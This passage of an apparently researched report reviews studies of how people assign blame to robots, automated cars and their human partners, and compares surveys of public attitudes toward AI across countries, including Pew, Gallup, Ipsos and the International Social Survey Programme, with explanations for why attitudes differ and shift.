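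A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 tested the idea in practice. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) describes how a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian crossing the road. Neither the car's software nor the back-up driver detected her at first. A few seconds before the crash, the software identified the need to brake, but the car did not brake, and the driver braked too late. A county prosecutor decided not to bring criminal charges against Uber, while the press focused on the driver's distraction. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

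Several parties could be blamed for this death. The driver's job was to watch the road, the engineers had built software that reacted too late to a pedestrian, and Uber had chosen to test it on public streets. All of them could have foreseen that the car might fail to stop for somebody. It was hard to decide how to divide the blame, and only the driver, who had the least control over the car's design, was held criminally responsible.

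The crash is an easy case, though, because the car had a human supervisor. Without one, people could still hold the engineers and the company responsible, because they could have foreseen this kind of failure. A responsibility gap is more plausible when nobody could have predicted even the kind of harm a machine would do.

### Lethal errors in the 2007 survey

In the 2007 Georgia Tech survey, Moshkina and Arkin asked how responsible different parties would be for a lethal error in war. Respondents rated each party separately, so they could hold several responsible at once. The table shows the share of the 116 members of the public who answered "significantly" or "very significantly".

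| Party | Soldier makes the error | Soldier controls the robot | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 87% | 90% | – |
| Higher military authorities | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| Politicians | 42% | 48% | 61% |
| Robot designer | – | 41% | 75% |
| Robot itself | – | 18% | 45% |

Respondents did not hold a soldier who controlled the robot any less responsible when the robot made the error. For the case where the robot acted alone, Moshkina and Arkin removed the soldier from the list of parties who could be held responsible. The percentages of respondents who held each of the other four parties responsible then rose by a total of 82 points, close to the 90% who had held the soldier responsible. The designer's percentage rose the most, by 34 points, and the robot's rose by 27. On average, respondents held about 2.7 parties responsible when a soldier controlled the robot and 2.6 when it acted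 alone.

Among all respondents, not only the public, the robot's share rose from 18% to 41%. People with policymaking experience were less likely than the public to hold politicians responsible for an autonomous robot's errors (46% compared with 61%), and those with military experience were less likely to hold the higher command responsible (71% compared with 79%). Each group may have been reluctant to blame its own members, but the samples were so small that the first difference is only just larger than chance would explain, and the second could easily be due to chance.

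Most of these respondents evidently saw no gap, since they held many people responsible. But the question did not distinguish blame from having to answer for an error. Someone might hold politicians responsible because they sent the army to war, without thinking the politicians did anything wrong. The survey also does not show whether respondents expected anyone to face consequences, since a person could believe that generals ought to answer for a robot's mistakes but doubt that they would.

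### Why anyone would blame a machine

Nearly half of the public in the 2007 survey held the robot itself responsible, a view many philosophers would call absurd. Psychologists explain both such answers and people's aversion to machines making moral decisions through mind perception, the extent to which people see a machine as able to think and feel.

For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, an adult woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that reacted to people with facial expressions and babble. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain. Answers in the 2,399 completed surveys varied along two main dimensions. Agency included self-control, planning, memory and telling right from wrong, while experience included hunger, fear,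 pain and joy. People thought God had a lot of agency but little experience.

In another of the surveys, respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, their answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in deserved punishment that each could account for, about 67% for agency and 5% for experience.

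This makes sense, because an agent can do wrong only if it could have understood what it was doing and done something else. A baby, for example, can feel pain but cannot plan a crime. By the same reasoning, people should blame a machine more if they think it can plan and control itself, whether or not they think it can feel.

The study provides little evidence about machines, however, because Kismet was the only robot among the characters. The correlation mainly reflects how people judge humans, animals and God. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) also argue that the two-part account of the mind is premature, and that it may describe how people see the differences between such characters rather than how they understand mental life. If they are right, agency may be too broad an idea to show which ability people have in mind when they blame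 a machine.

According to Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues argue that people are more likely to hold a machine morally responsible if it seems able to act without human input. The Georgia Tech respondents' answers fit this argument, since the share of responsibility they gave the robot more than doubled once it made its own decisions. But they may have reasoned that whoever decides is responsible, without thinking the robot had a mind.

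### A robot that withheld a prize

Respondents in these surveys judged imaginary events, but *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which a robot actually treated people unfairly. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that ran a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize. At the end, Robovie wrongly told each student they had not found enough items to win. Some students argued, and some accused the robot of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

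In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students attributed some moral accountability to Robovie. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. With 40 students, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the share could be anywhere from half to four fifths even among similar students. A student could also attribute "some" accountability to the robot while thinking that most of the fault lay with the people who made it.

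People in another room controlled Robovie, Time magazine reported, so the students were reacting to a machine with the conversational skill of a human being. No robot in 2012 could have argued its case like that on its own. Chatbots now can, so the experiment may be a better guide to how people react to machines today than to how they reacted then.

### Robots that let people die

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgements of a robot and a human in the same situation. In the story, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train that is about to kill several miners. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill one man working there. American participants blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

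Malle and colleagues took this as a sign that people apply different moral rules to robots. Later work supports a difference in blame more strongly than a difference in rules. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalyzed the 2015 data in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and found that 73.5% thought the robot was permitted to switch the train and 65.4% thought the human was. With only 127 participants, that gap could be due to chance. In further US studies, people applied the same rules to robots and humans.

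Komatsu and colleagues also ran two new experiments. In the first, 503 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site read the train story. In the second, Japanese students and American online workers read a more gruesome version, in which saving four miners meant opening a chute and dropping a worker to his death. Each participant read about a human or a robot that either acted or did nothing, then marked on a slider how much blame the human or robot deserved.

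| Average blame | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, switched the train | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Japan, did not switch the train | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Japan and US, opened the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Japan and US, did not open the chute | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the human and the robot almost equally for acting, but blamed the robot 8 or 9 points more for doing nothing. This is probably because people can imagine why a man could not bring himself to kill a fellow worker, and forgive him for not acting, but find it harder to imagine a robot having such a reason.

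In the chute experiment, participants blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, with a standardised difference of 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States. Taken alone, the American result could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the results of earlier studies with over 3,000 Americans. The difference was larger among participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible. In both countries, they gave the robot about 17 points more blame than the human for not opening it.

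These averages leave out people who refused to judge the robot. In the chute experiment, 25.1% of the Americans and 18.7% of the Japanese who read about a robot wrote that it was only a machine or that its designers were at fault. Komatsu and colleagues excluded these people before comparing blame. If they had all given the robot no blame, its average for doing nothing would have been about 19 instead of 23.7, and the gap between robot and human would have shrunk from 9 points to 4. The experiments show how people blame a robot once they accept that it can deserve blame, but they overstate how much blame the whole population would give it.

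The comparison between the countries only partly supports the mind-perception account. Japanese participants rated the agency of robots higher than Americans did (7.3 versus 6.0 on a ten-point scale) and were less likely to refuse to judge the robot, as the account predicts. But the agency ratings did not explain the difference in refusals, and Japanese participants gave less blame overall, to humans and robots taken together. Answers to the agency questions did not correlate well with one another, so the link might still appear with a better measure.

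### Drivers and their automated cars

In the mine scenario, the robot or the repairman decides alone. Most machines in use share control with a person, and the results are very different in those cases. Awad, Levine and six colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers, and the other monitors and can take over. Either could be a human or the car's software. In Tesla's Autopilot, the software steers and the human monitors, while Toyota's Guardian reverses these roles.

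The result depended on who had made a mistake. In some crashes, the first driver was steering safely and the second swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver far more, by 64 points out of 100 in the first study, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. In other crashes, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both were at fault. In these cases, people blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows by how much in each of the five studies.

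| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short account of a crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short account of a crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, matched to the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

The first three studies averaged the answers to two questions, one about blame and one about how much each driver caused the death, so they cannot show whether people distinguished blame from causation.

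People seem to blame a machine less when it works with a human. In the second study, a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian scored 75.6. The software scored 59.5 when a human was supposed to monitor it, and 48.5 when it was supposed to monitor a human. Awad and Levine suggest that people prefer to explain an event by someone's choice rather than by a physical cause, and may see the software as something in between. Some participants may also have meant only that the car caused the harm, as when people blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes.

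The result went in the same direction in every study, but its size varied. The fourth and fifth studies used the same kind of article, yet the gap fell from 10.7 points in the fourth to 2.6 in the fifth, for which YouGov recruited a sample that resembled the US population. Chance cannot explain a fall that large, and most likely the people in the earlier studies differed from Americans in general. The true gap in the fifth study is probably between 1 and 4 points.

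In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the study, suggests that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve car makers. He and his colleagues fear that juries would then put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars, and say federal safety rules may be necessary. They point out that American car makers once escaped most liability for injured passengers because courts blamed drivers. This lasted until the 1960s, when new laws required cars that protected people in a crash.

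The fifth study gives this fear little support. Its participants rated the blame due to the car or its maker at about 66 out of 100, and the blame due to the human only slightly higher. Jurors also hear days of evidence, and average ratings of a short article predict verdicts poorly. Press coverage may do more than instinct to shift blame. After a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of it.

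The mine and car experiments suggest that whether people blame a machine more or less than a human depends on the situation. A machine on its own may get more blame than a human would for failing to act, but a machine with a human partner gets less blame than that partner when both fail. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) describe the research on this question as mixed.

None of these experiments involved a chatbot or an AI agent. Awad and Levine expect similar patterns where doctors, judges and soldiers work with AI. If they are right, somebody who lets an agent send a disastrous email without reading it will get more of the blame than the agent or the company that built it. But the result could differ for chatbots because, unlike a car that hits a pedestrian, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice harms people only if somebody follows it, which gives people another reason to blame the user.

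### Whether blaming a machine excuses its makers

Kneer, a philosopher at the University of Zürich, finds it disconcerting that people blame robots, because this might shift blame away from the machine's owners, users or designers. Time raised the same worry after the Robovie experiment, saying that if robots are to blame, then nobody is. A company would have an interest in having the robot blamed, since a robot cannot pay damages or lose a career.

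In the 2007 answers, the public held both the robot and its designer more responsible when the robot began to act alone. The share of people who held the robot significantly responsible rose from 18% to 45%, and the share who held the designer significantly responsible rose from 41% to 75%. Since 45% and 75% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the public held both significantly responsible. These answers count against the worry that blaming the machine spares somebody else, which depends on people having a fixed amount of blame to hand out. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that the robot and its maker should both take on more responsibility as the soldier loses control.

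But the robot's independence could have raised both shares for separate reasons. The designer's share might have risen even further if respondents had not been able to choose the robot. To find out, a researcher would have to offer the robot as a choice to only a random half of the respondents and compare how the two halves judged the designer.

In the mine experiments, some people refused to blame the robot because they thought its programmers deserved the blame. This suggests that some people do treat robot and maker as alternatives, though not in the way Kneer fears. In the car experiments, people gave similar ratings whether the researchers asked about the car or the company that designed it. Awad and Levine think participants who blamed the car may have had its maker in mind. If so, blaming a machine is partly a way of blaming the company that made it, and does not protect the company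 from blame.

This evidence suggests that automation exposes users to blame more than it protects makers from it. People seldom seem to blame only the machine, but they readily blame a person who was supposed to be watching it. A company could exploit this by keeping a human nominally in charge of a system that nobody could supervise properly. Awad and Levine also warn that drivers might learn not to correct a car's mistakes, because people put more blame on whoever steps in and gets it wrong.

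Experiments on blame do not establish that people want companies to pay for harm. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, but such standards aim to prevent harm and do not determine who compensates the victims. A person could want strict standards and still think a company that met them should owe nothing if something went wrong.

### What can be said about change

These results do not establish a trend, because the studies measured different things and their samples were quite different kinds of volunteers. In 2007, 45% of the public sample held an autonomous robot "significantly" responsible. In 2012, 65% of students attributed some accountability to Robovie. In the 2021 chute experiment, about 75% of Americans were prepared to judge a robot, including those who found it blameless. The Georgia Tech questions and the Robovie encounter each provide only one measurement,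 and the car experiments were too close together in time to show a change in opinion.

Malle and his colleagues used versions of the mine story in several studies, which makes it the closest thing to a repeated measure. In their earlier American studies, an average of 32% of participants refused to treat the robot as something that could deserve blame, compared with 25% in the chute experiment. The difference is slightly larger than chance would produce. Americans may have been getting used to the idea of a robot as a moral agent, but the earlier figure combines different versions of the story, and neither sample was nationally representative.

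There is a better series on whether people think machines have minds. The Sentience Institute, which studies the moral standing of animals and AI, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey on American samples that match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Pauketat and colleagues report on one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. They found that in 2021 people ascribed more of a mind to AI, and felt more moral concern for its welfare, than the researchers had predicted. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that both had risen significantly by 2023.

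The rise should be treated with caution. The Sentience Institute made 93 comparisons between its 2021 and 2023 surveys, and nine were statistically significant. If it did not correct for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about five significant results at the usual 5% threshold. The institute also warns against reading much into two survey waves.

The rise in perceived mind may not have lasted. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports an average mind-perception score of 45.6 in the next wave, a national sample of 1,099 adults surveyed in late 2024. If the score is a plain average of its items, it is close to the 2021 level and below the 2023 level. In the same wave, 17% believed that sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or awareness of its own, already existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure.

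Even a lasting rise in the score would not have shown that people had become more willing to blame machines. The score combines questions about feeling with questions about thinking, and in Gray and colleagues' study only agency was strongly related to deserving punishment. Moral concern is an even worse measure of blame, because it is about what people owe a machine rather than what the machine could be held responsible for. Someone who worries that a chatbot can suffer might be less willing to punish it.

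The 2024 wave also shows that a difference between samples can easily be mistaken for a change in attitudes. The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for pay. These people scored 5 points lower on mind perception than the national sample, although both groups answered in the same two months. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 82% of the survey's items, and adjusting for age, politics and experience with AI did not remove the gaps. Many experiments on blame recruit on similar websites. They can still show whether people judge a robot differently from a human, but a researcher who compared one with a national survey from another year might see a trend where only the samples differed.

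In the AIMS survey, views on what developers should do changed most steadily. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, excluding people with no opinion. Each increase is about as large as chance could produce, but the total rise is about twice that.

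## How attitudes differ between countries

People have long claimed that the Japanese love robots and Westerners fear them, and they usually point to popular culture. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, the robot hero of a 1950s comic, while Westerners had Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. Some add that Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, teaches that objects can have spirits, so a lifelike machine may seem less disturbing there.

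### Japan and the West

For *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo …* (2007), Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Its 14 questions covered interaction with robots, their influence on society and emotions in dealing with them. Americans had the most positive attitude and Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than suggested by the stereotype that they are especially fond of robots.

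About half the study's participants came from universities and half from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Community members viewed robots more favourably, so a country with a larger share of them in its sample would seem keener on robots. The study also averaged only 67 people per country, too few to rank countries reliably. Its results suggest that Japanese people are not much more enthusiastic about robots than people in the other countries studied, though they may be slightly more enthusiastic.

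MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2009), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared academic staff at a Japanese and an American university. They asked for opinions and also used implicit tests, which measure how quickly people pair ideas and are harder to answer strategically. The Japanese staff reported much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans and weapons more strongly with robots. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that Japan's history, economy and government policy explain its many robots better than attitudes do. Academics are not typical of either country, but the two groups had similar jobs and education.

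Newer evidence is more consistent with the old claim. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running academic project. On average across these countries, 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. People in Japan and South Korea were more at ease with both.

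Part of that difference may come from how people use answer scales. Respondents rated their comfort from 0 to 10, and Bautista and colleagues counted scores of 0 to 3 as uncomfortable, so someone who picks 5 out of habit would not count as uncomfortable. In a 1995 comparison of secondary-school students, Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of a scale more often than American and Canadian students, although the differences were small.

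Japanese answers to Ipsos' surveys also suggest restraint more than affection. In Stanford HAI's chart of 2025 responses to eight statements about AI from over 30 countries, Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement. The statements covered nervousness as well as excitement and trust. In the blame experiments, too, Japanese participants blamed humans and robots, taken together, less than Americans did. The Japanese may be somewhat more comfortable with particular machines, but there is no good evidence that they are unusually enthusiastic about robots or AI in general.

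### Two surveys of 37 countries

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published international surveys within a week of each other that gave very different impressions. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented Gallup's results, from a project with Microsoft, as evidence of widespread optimism. In 34 of 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

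Pew's report, by Lippert and three colleagues, also covered 37 countries but led with pessimism about jobs. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to add them in 34 of the 37. Nigerians were almost evenly split, and in Thailand and the Philippines more people were unsure.

| | Gallup and Microsoft | Pew |
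|---|---|---|
| Interviews | April to July 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Feelings | More positive than negative in 34 countries | Median of 37% more concerned than excited, 41% equally both |
| Expected effects | In 25 countries, most of those aware of AI expect better daily lives | Median of 46% expect fewer jobs, 9% more jobs |
| United States | 74% feel worry | 52% more concerned than excited |
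| Canada | 64% of those aware of AI feel worry | 50% more concerned than excited |

The interviews overlapped in time, so a change in the news is unlikely to explain the contrast. Differences between the questions explain much of it. Gallup measured positive and negative feelings separately, and curiosity was by far the most common feeling, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Gallup evidently counts curiosity as positive, but people can also be curious about things that frighten them.

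Canada shows how much the form of the question matters. Among Canadians who knew of AI, 64% felt worried, yet Canada was not one of the three countries where negative feelings were more common than positive ones. If the 64% and the country comparison cover the same people, more than 64% must have reported a positive feeling, and at least 28% must have reported both kinds. A curious but worried Canadian adds to the positive total in Gallup's survey but may well count as more concerned than excited in Pew's, which asks which feeling is stronger.

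The two surveys also differed in that Gallup asked whether AI would improve people's daily lives and help their country, while Pew asked about jobs and inequality. An office worker could expect AI to reduce her paperwork and still think it will leave fewer jobs for others. In every country that Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Even in Pakistan, the most hopeful country on this question, only 24% expected the gap to narrow.

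Gallup's figures on expected effects leave out people who had not heard of AI. In the median country, 81% had heard of it, so 51% of those aware of AI would be only 41% of all adults. Pew's results on jobs include people without a firm view, and a median of 25% said they were not sure.

The choice of countries probably made Gallup's results somewhat more positive. Its first release did not cover Australia, which was the most concerned country in Pew's survey and tied with South Korea as the most pessimistic about jobs. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each country for that release and plans to extend the project to 140 countries. Among the countries in both surveys, Gallup and Pew mostly agree about which are more worried. Both found high levels of worry in the United States and Canada, and both found Israelis hopeful. Their results for these countries differ mainly because the two surveys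 asked different questions.

Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told the news site 404 Media that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". He cited the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta, and said he had not seen results for Germany or France. Egypt and Palestine are exceptions. Diego-Rosell suggested that living with a lot of stress may affect how people there feel about AI, but Gallup's data cannot separate that stress from their feelings about AI.

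### Trust in the accuracy of AI's answers

Gallup's survey also asked about trust, but only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. A median of 36% trusted it a lot. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quotes Diego-Rosell's warning that trust can also be about safety, fairness, privacy and whether AI serves people's interests.

The figure is therefore not evidence that trust is lower than in the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues, where 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Many of Gallup's respondents had also never used AI. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports a median of 57%. The 43% that Gault gives as the median share of daily users is almost certainly the share who had ever used AI. Daily use was highest in Singapore, at only 46%.

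People who used AI every day generally trusted its answers more and worried less. Diego-Rosell says the biggest question the survey leaves open is whether daily use causes these attitudes or results from them. Even among daily users in the United States, only 45% trusted AI's answers and 68% were worried, compared with 74% of all adults.

Differences in how often people use AI cannot explain why some countries are more hopeful about it than others. In Canada, 29% of people used AI every day, and more than half of those daily users had fears about it. In China, daily use was only a little higher, at 35%, but 90% of people reported positive feelings about AI.

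### Online samples and the case of Latin America

The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly online survey, supports the idea of a regional divide. In its fifth edition, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous.

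In Pew's 2026 survey, however, 52% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the United States. Part of the difference may lie in the questions, because a person can look forward to new products and still dislike AI's growing role in daily life. The samples also differ. Pew interviews people in person in countries where many are offline, while Ipsos surveys most of its respondents online. Ipsos warns that its samples in Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and represent its more "connected" part.

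Surveys that miss people who use the internet less probably make AI look more popular than it is. Poushter and colleagues found in 2025 that older people, women, people with less education and those who used the internet less often were especially likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous*, which reports on the 2023 wave of 22,816 people, also found more optimism among the young and highly educated. Most of the 31 national samples in that wave also excluded people over 74, which in Japan leaves out about a sixth of the population.

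Gallup runs the World Risk Poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and interviews people by telephone or in person. In 2019 it asked people in 142 countries whether AI, described as machines or robots that can think and make decisions, would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. About six in ten East Asians expected it to help. In Latin America and the Caribbean, one of the most pessimistic regions in the world, about half expected it to harm and about a quarter expected it to help.

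East Asian optimism therefore appears in both kinds of sample, but Latin American optimism may be limited largely to people who answer online surveys. The World Risk Poll is an imperfect test of this, because mentioning robots could have made people think of lost factory jobs, and opinion may have changed since 2019. Brazil's result in Pew's survey makes it less likely that wording or date alone explains the difference.

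Sampling methods can also vary within one survey. For a poll commissioned by Google, Ipsos (2025) drew its American respondents from a probability panel. In other countries it used volunteer panels and river sampling (recruiting people while they browse the web). If Americans were more pessimistic than everyone else in such a poll, the difference in sampling could explain some of the gap.

### Changes since 2019

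Few international survey series can show whether these differences grew, because pollsters keep adding countries. In Pew's surveys, the median share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 34% across 25 countries in 2025 to 37% across 37 countries in 2026, but the added countries could account for the whole rise.

Results for single countries are more useful. Lippert and colleagues report growing concern only "in some places". According to АПН, young people account for recent increases, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Roughly half of Australians and Brazilians were already more concerned than excited in 2025, so their latest figures, 53% and 52%, do not suggest a dramatic change. With two samples of 1,000, a difference of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. Pew has earlier data on jobs only for the United States, so these surveys cannot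 show whether pessimism about jobs spread elsewhere.

The Ipsos AI Monitor has repeated its questions more often. Its averages have changed little since the jump between 2022 and 2023, but some countries have moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, agreement with several statements rose strongly in Indonesia, while trust, excitement and belief in AI's benefits fell in some other countries. Some of these changes will be noise, because with eight statements in 30 countries, about 12 changes would look significant by chance alone. Indonesia's several large increases seem harder to dismiss, but the same people answered all eight statements, so an unusually enthusiastic sample would have raised most of the answers together.

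In the World Risk Poll, worldwide opinion hardly changed between 2019 and 2021. In both years, about four in ten people expected AI mostly to help and about three in ten expected it mostly to harm, although the 2021 poll covered fewer countries.

Attitudes differed between countries before ChatGPT. Moessner, Sedley and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries on six continents and found a widespread belief that AI would significantly affect society. People disagreed more about whether the effect would be good. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed studies from 2014 to 2023, which often found that people in China and India were more positive than Americans and Britons.

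### How far wealth explains worry

Pew found that concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries, where people were also much more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. Some of the gap in job expectations comes from uncertainty. In many middle-income countries, poorer and less educated people were less likely to predict job losses, largely because more of them were unsure.

Uncertainty does not fully explain the difference between countries, because Americans and Nigerians who predicted a change in the number of jobs also disagreed sharply. In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more, so 93% of those who predicted a change predicted a loss. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more, so 49% of those who predicted a change predicted a loss.

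Other surveys have found strong worry in poorer countries. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which focuses on Generation Z, strong concern about AI's dangers was at 40% in both India and the United States, 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, and below 20% in parts of Europe. In the International Social Survey Programme, worry about AI taking over jobs was most common in the Philippines, at about 82%, compared with 68% in the United States and 43% in Finland.

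The Filipino result shows how much answers depend on the question. When Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, many Filipinos did not know. Most were worried when the social survey asked about machines taking over many jobs, since people can worry about something without predicting it. The dates may matter too, because the social survey's interviews began in late 2022 in some countries and finished in early 2026 in others.

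Nationality is also a weak guide to what any one person thinks. Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, about the same as Gnambs and Appel's data show for robots within Europe. They used a model that gives each country its own level of worry, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the number of worried people divided by the number of others. In such a model, the standard formula is:

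share between countries = τ² / (τ² + π²/3)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the countries' levels, and π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance the model assumes among individuals. If the share is 6%, τ is about 0.46. If an average of 60% of people worry about jobs, the figure would be about 49% in a country one standard deviation below the average and about 70% in a country one standard deviation above it. A share of 6% is therefore compatible with gaps of about 20 points between countries.

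### Why people in rich countries may worry more

One explanation is that people in poorer or fast-growing economies expect AI to raise their incomes, while people in rich countries have more to lose. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, on a June 2026 poll by Public First, describes a growing gap between advanced economies and others. But wealth alone does not produce pessimism. Singapore is one of the richest countries, yet 77% of Singaporeans who knew of AI expected it to help their country, compared with 36% of Americans. Expected growth might explain the difference better than wealth. These surveys did not measure how much people expected AI to add to their own income, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

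Another possible reason for the gap between rich and poor countries in Pew's results, suggested by TechSpot, is that AI threatens office work more than farming or street trading. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, though it expected many of those workers to benefit. Pew also found that educated people in middle-income countries were more likely to predict job losses, which fits this explanation because they are more likely to work in offices.

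Exposure to job losses explains pessimism about jobs better than it explains general concern. South Koreans were the most likely to expect AI to widen inequality, at 54%, and tied with Australians in expecting fewer jobs. Yet South Korea was not among the countries most concerned about AI in daily life. АПН lists it among the countries where excitement outweighed concern, although TechSpot reports that Israel was the only one. The Philippines' large call-centre industry could explain why Filipinos worry about jobs, but not why they were also the least comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery.

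Trust in government might affect attitudes toward AI because people who expect the state to control AI have less reason to fear it. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) presents trust, awareness and knowledge as factors that reduce uncertainty about AI across 20 economies. Greece fits this explanation, since only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI in 2025 and roughly half were more concerned than excited about it. But Americans were just as concerned that year, although 44% trusted their country to regulate AI. Distrust may add to worry, but it does not explain why these two countries were equally concerned.

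Gault points to media coverage, noting that Americans have repeatedly heard company insiders warn that AI could end all life. The most widely reported of these warnings came in September 2026, after Gallup had finished its interviews, so they cannot explain its American results. The amount of coverage does not explain them either, since more than half of people in Japan, Germany and Singapore told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% of Americans. The tone of the coverage could still matter, but testing that would require comparing news stories in each country with what people there believe.

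People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with statements or choose strong answers. Indonesians were among the most enthusiastic in the Ipsos survey and among the most strongly concerned in GlobeScan's. They may have both strong hopes and strong fears, or they may tend to give strong answers to both kinds of question. This tendency would inflate optimism in surveys that ask people whether they agree with favourable statements. It should have much less effect on Pew's question, in which people compare their concern with their excitement, yet Pew also found that concern was more widespread in rich countries.

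## What caused the shifts

Europeans became less positive about robots between 2012 and 2017, Americans' concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and some polls showed American opinion becoming more negative again between 2025 and 2026. A good explanation of these three changes also has to account for the periods when opinion barely changed.

An event that comes just before a shift in attitudes may not have caused it. Something else may have happened in the same months, or opinion may already have been moving. A better test is to compare how much different groups changed. If job losses made people worry, worry should have grown most among workers whose jobs AI can do. If every group moved by about the same amount, the cause was probably something that reached everyone, such as the news. Even this comparison can mislead, because groups differ in many ways at once.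 An experiment would settle the matter, but it was not possible to release ChatGPT to a random half of the United States and withhold it from the rest.

### Technology coming closer

Europeans may have become less favourable towards robots because robots were no longer a distant prospect. Gnambs and Appel draw on the psychologist Neal Miller's 1944 model of how people respond to something they find both attractive and alarming. As it comes closer, both feelings grow, but the alarm grows faster. Suppose that while robot carers are decades away, a man's attraction to the idea has a strength of 6 and his alarm a strength of 3. When a care home offers one to his mother, the attraction may rise to 7 and the alarm to 8. He now opposes robot carers, although he has learnt nothing new about them.

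The model predicts that opinion will worsen as a technology arrives, and most of all for the uses that arrive first. Robots were already common in factories, and comfort with a robot at work fell further than anything else in the European surveys. But driverless cars also came closer to arriving between 2014 and 2017, and comfort with them rose slightly. So did comfort with robot surgery, although robots were already assisting surgeons. Gnambs and Appel had no measure of how near people thought each use was, so they could not test the model directly. They also acknowledge that their data cannot show causes.

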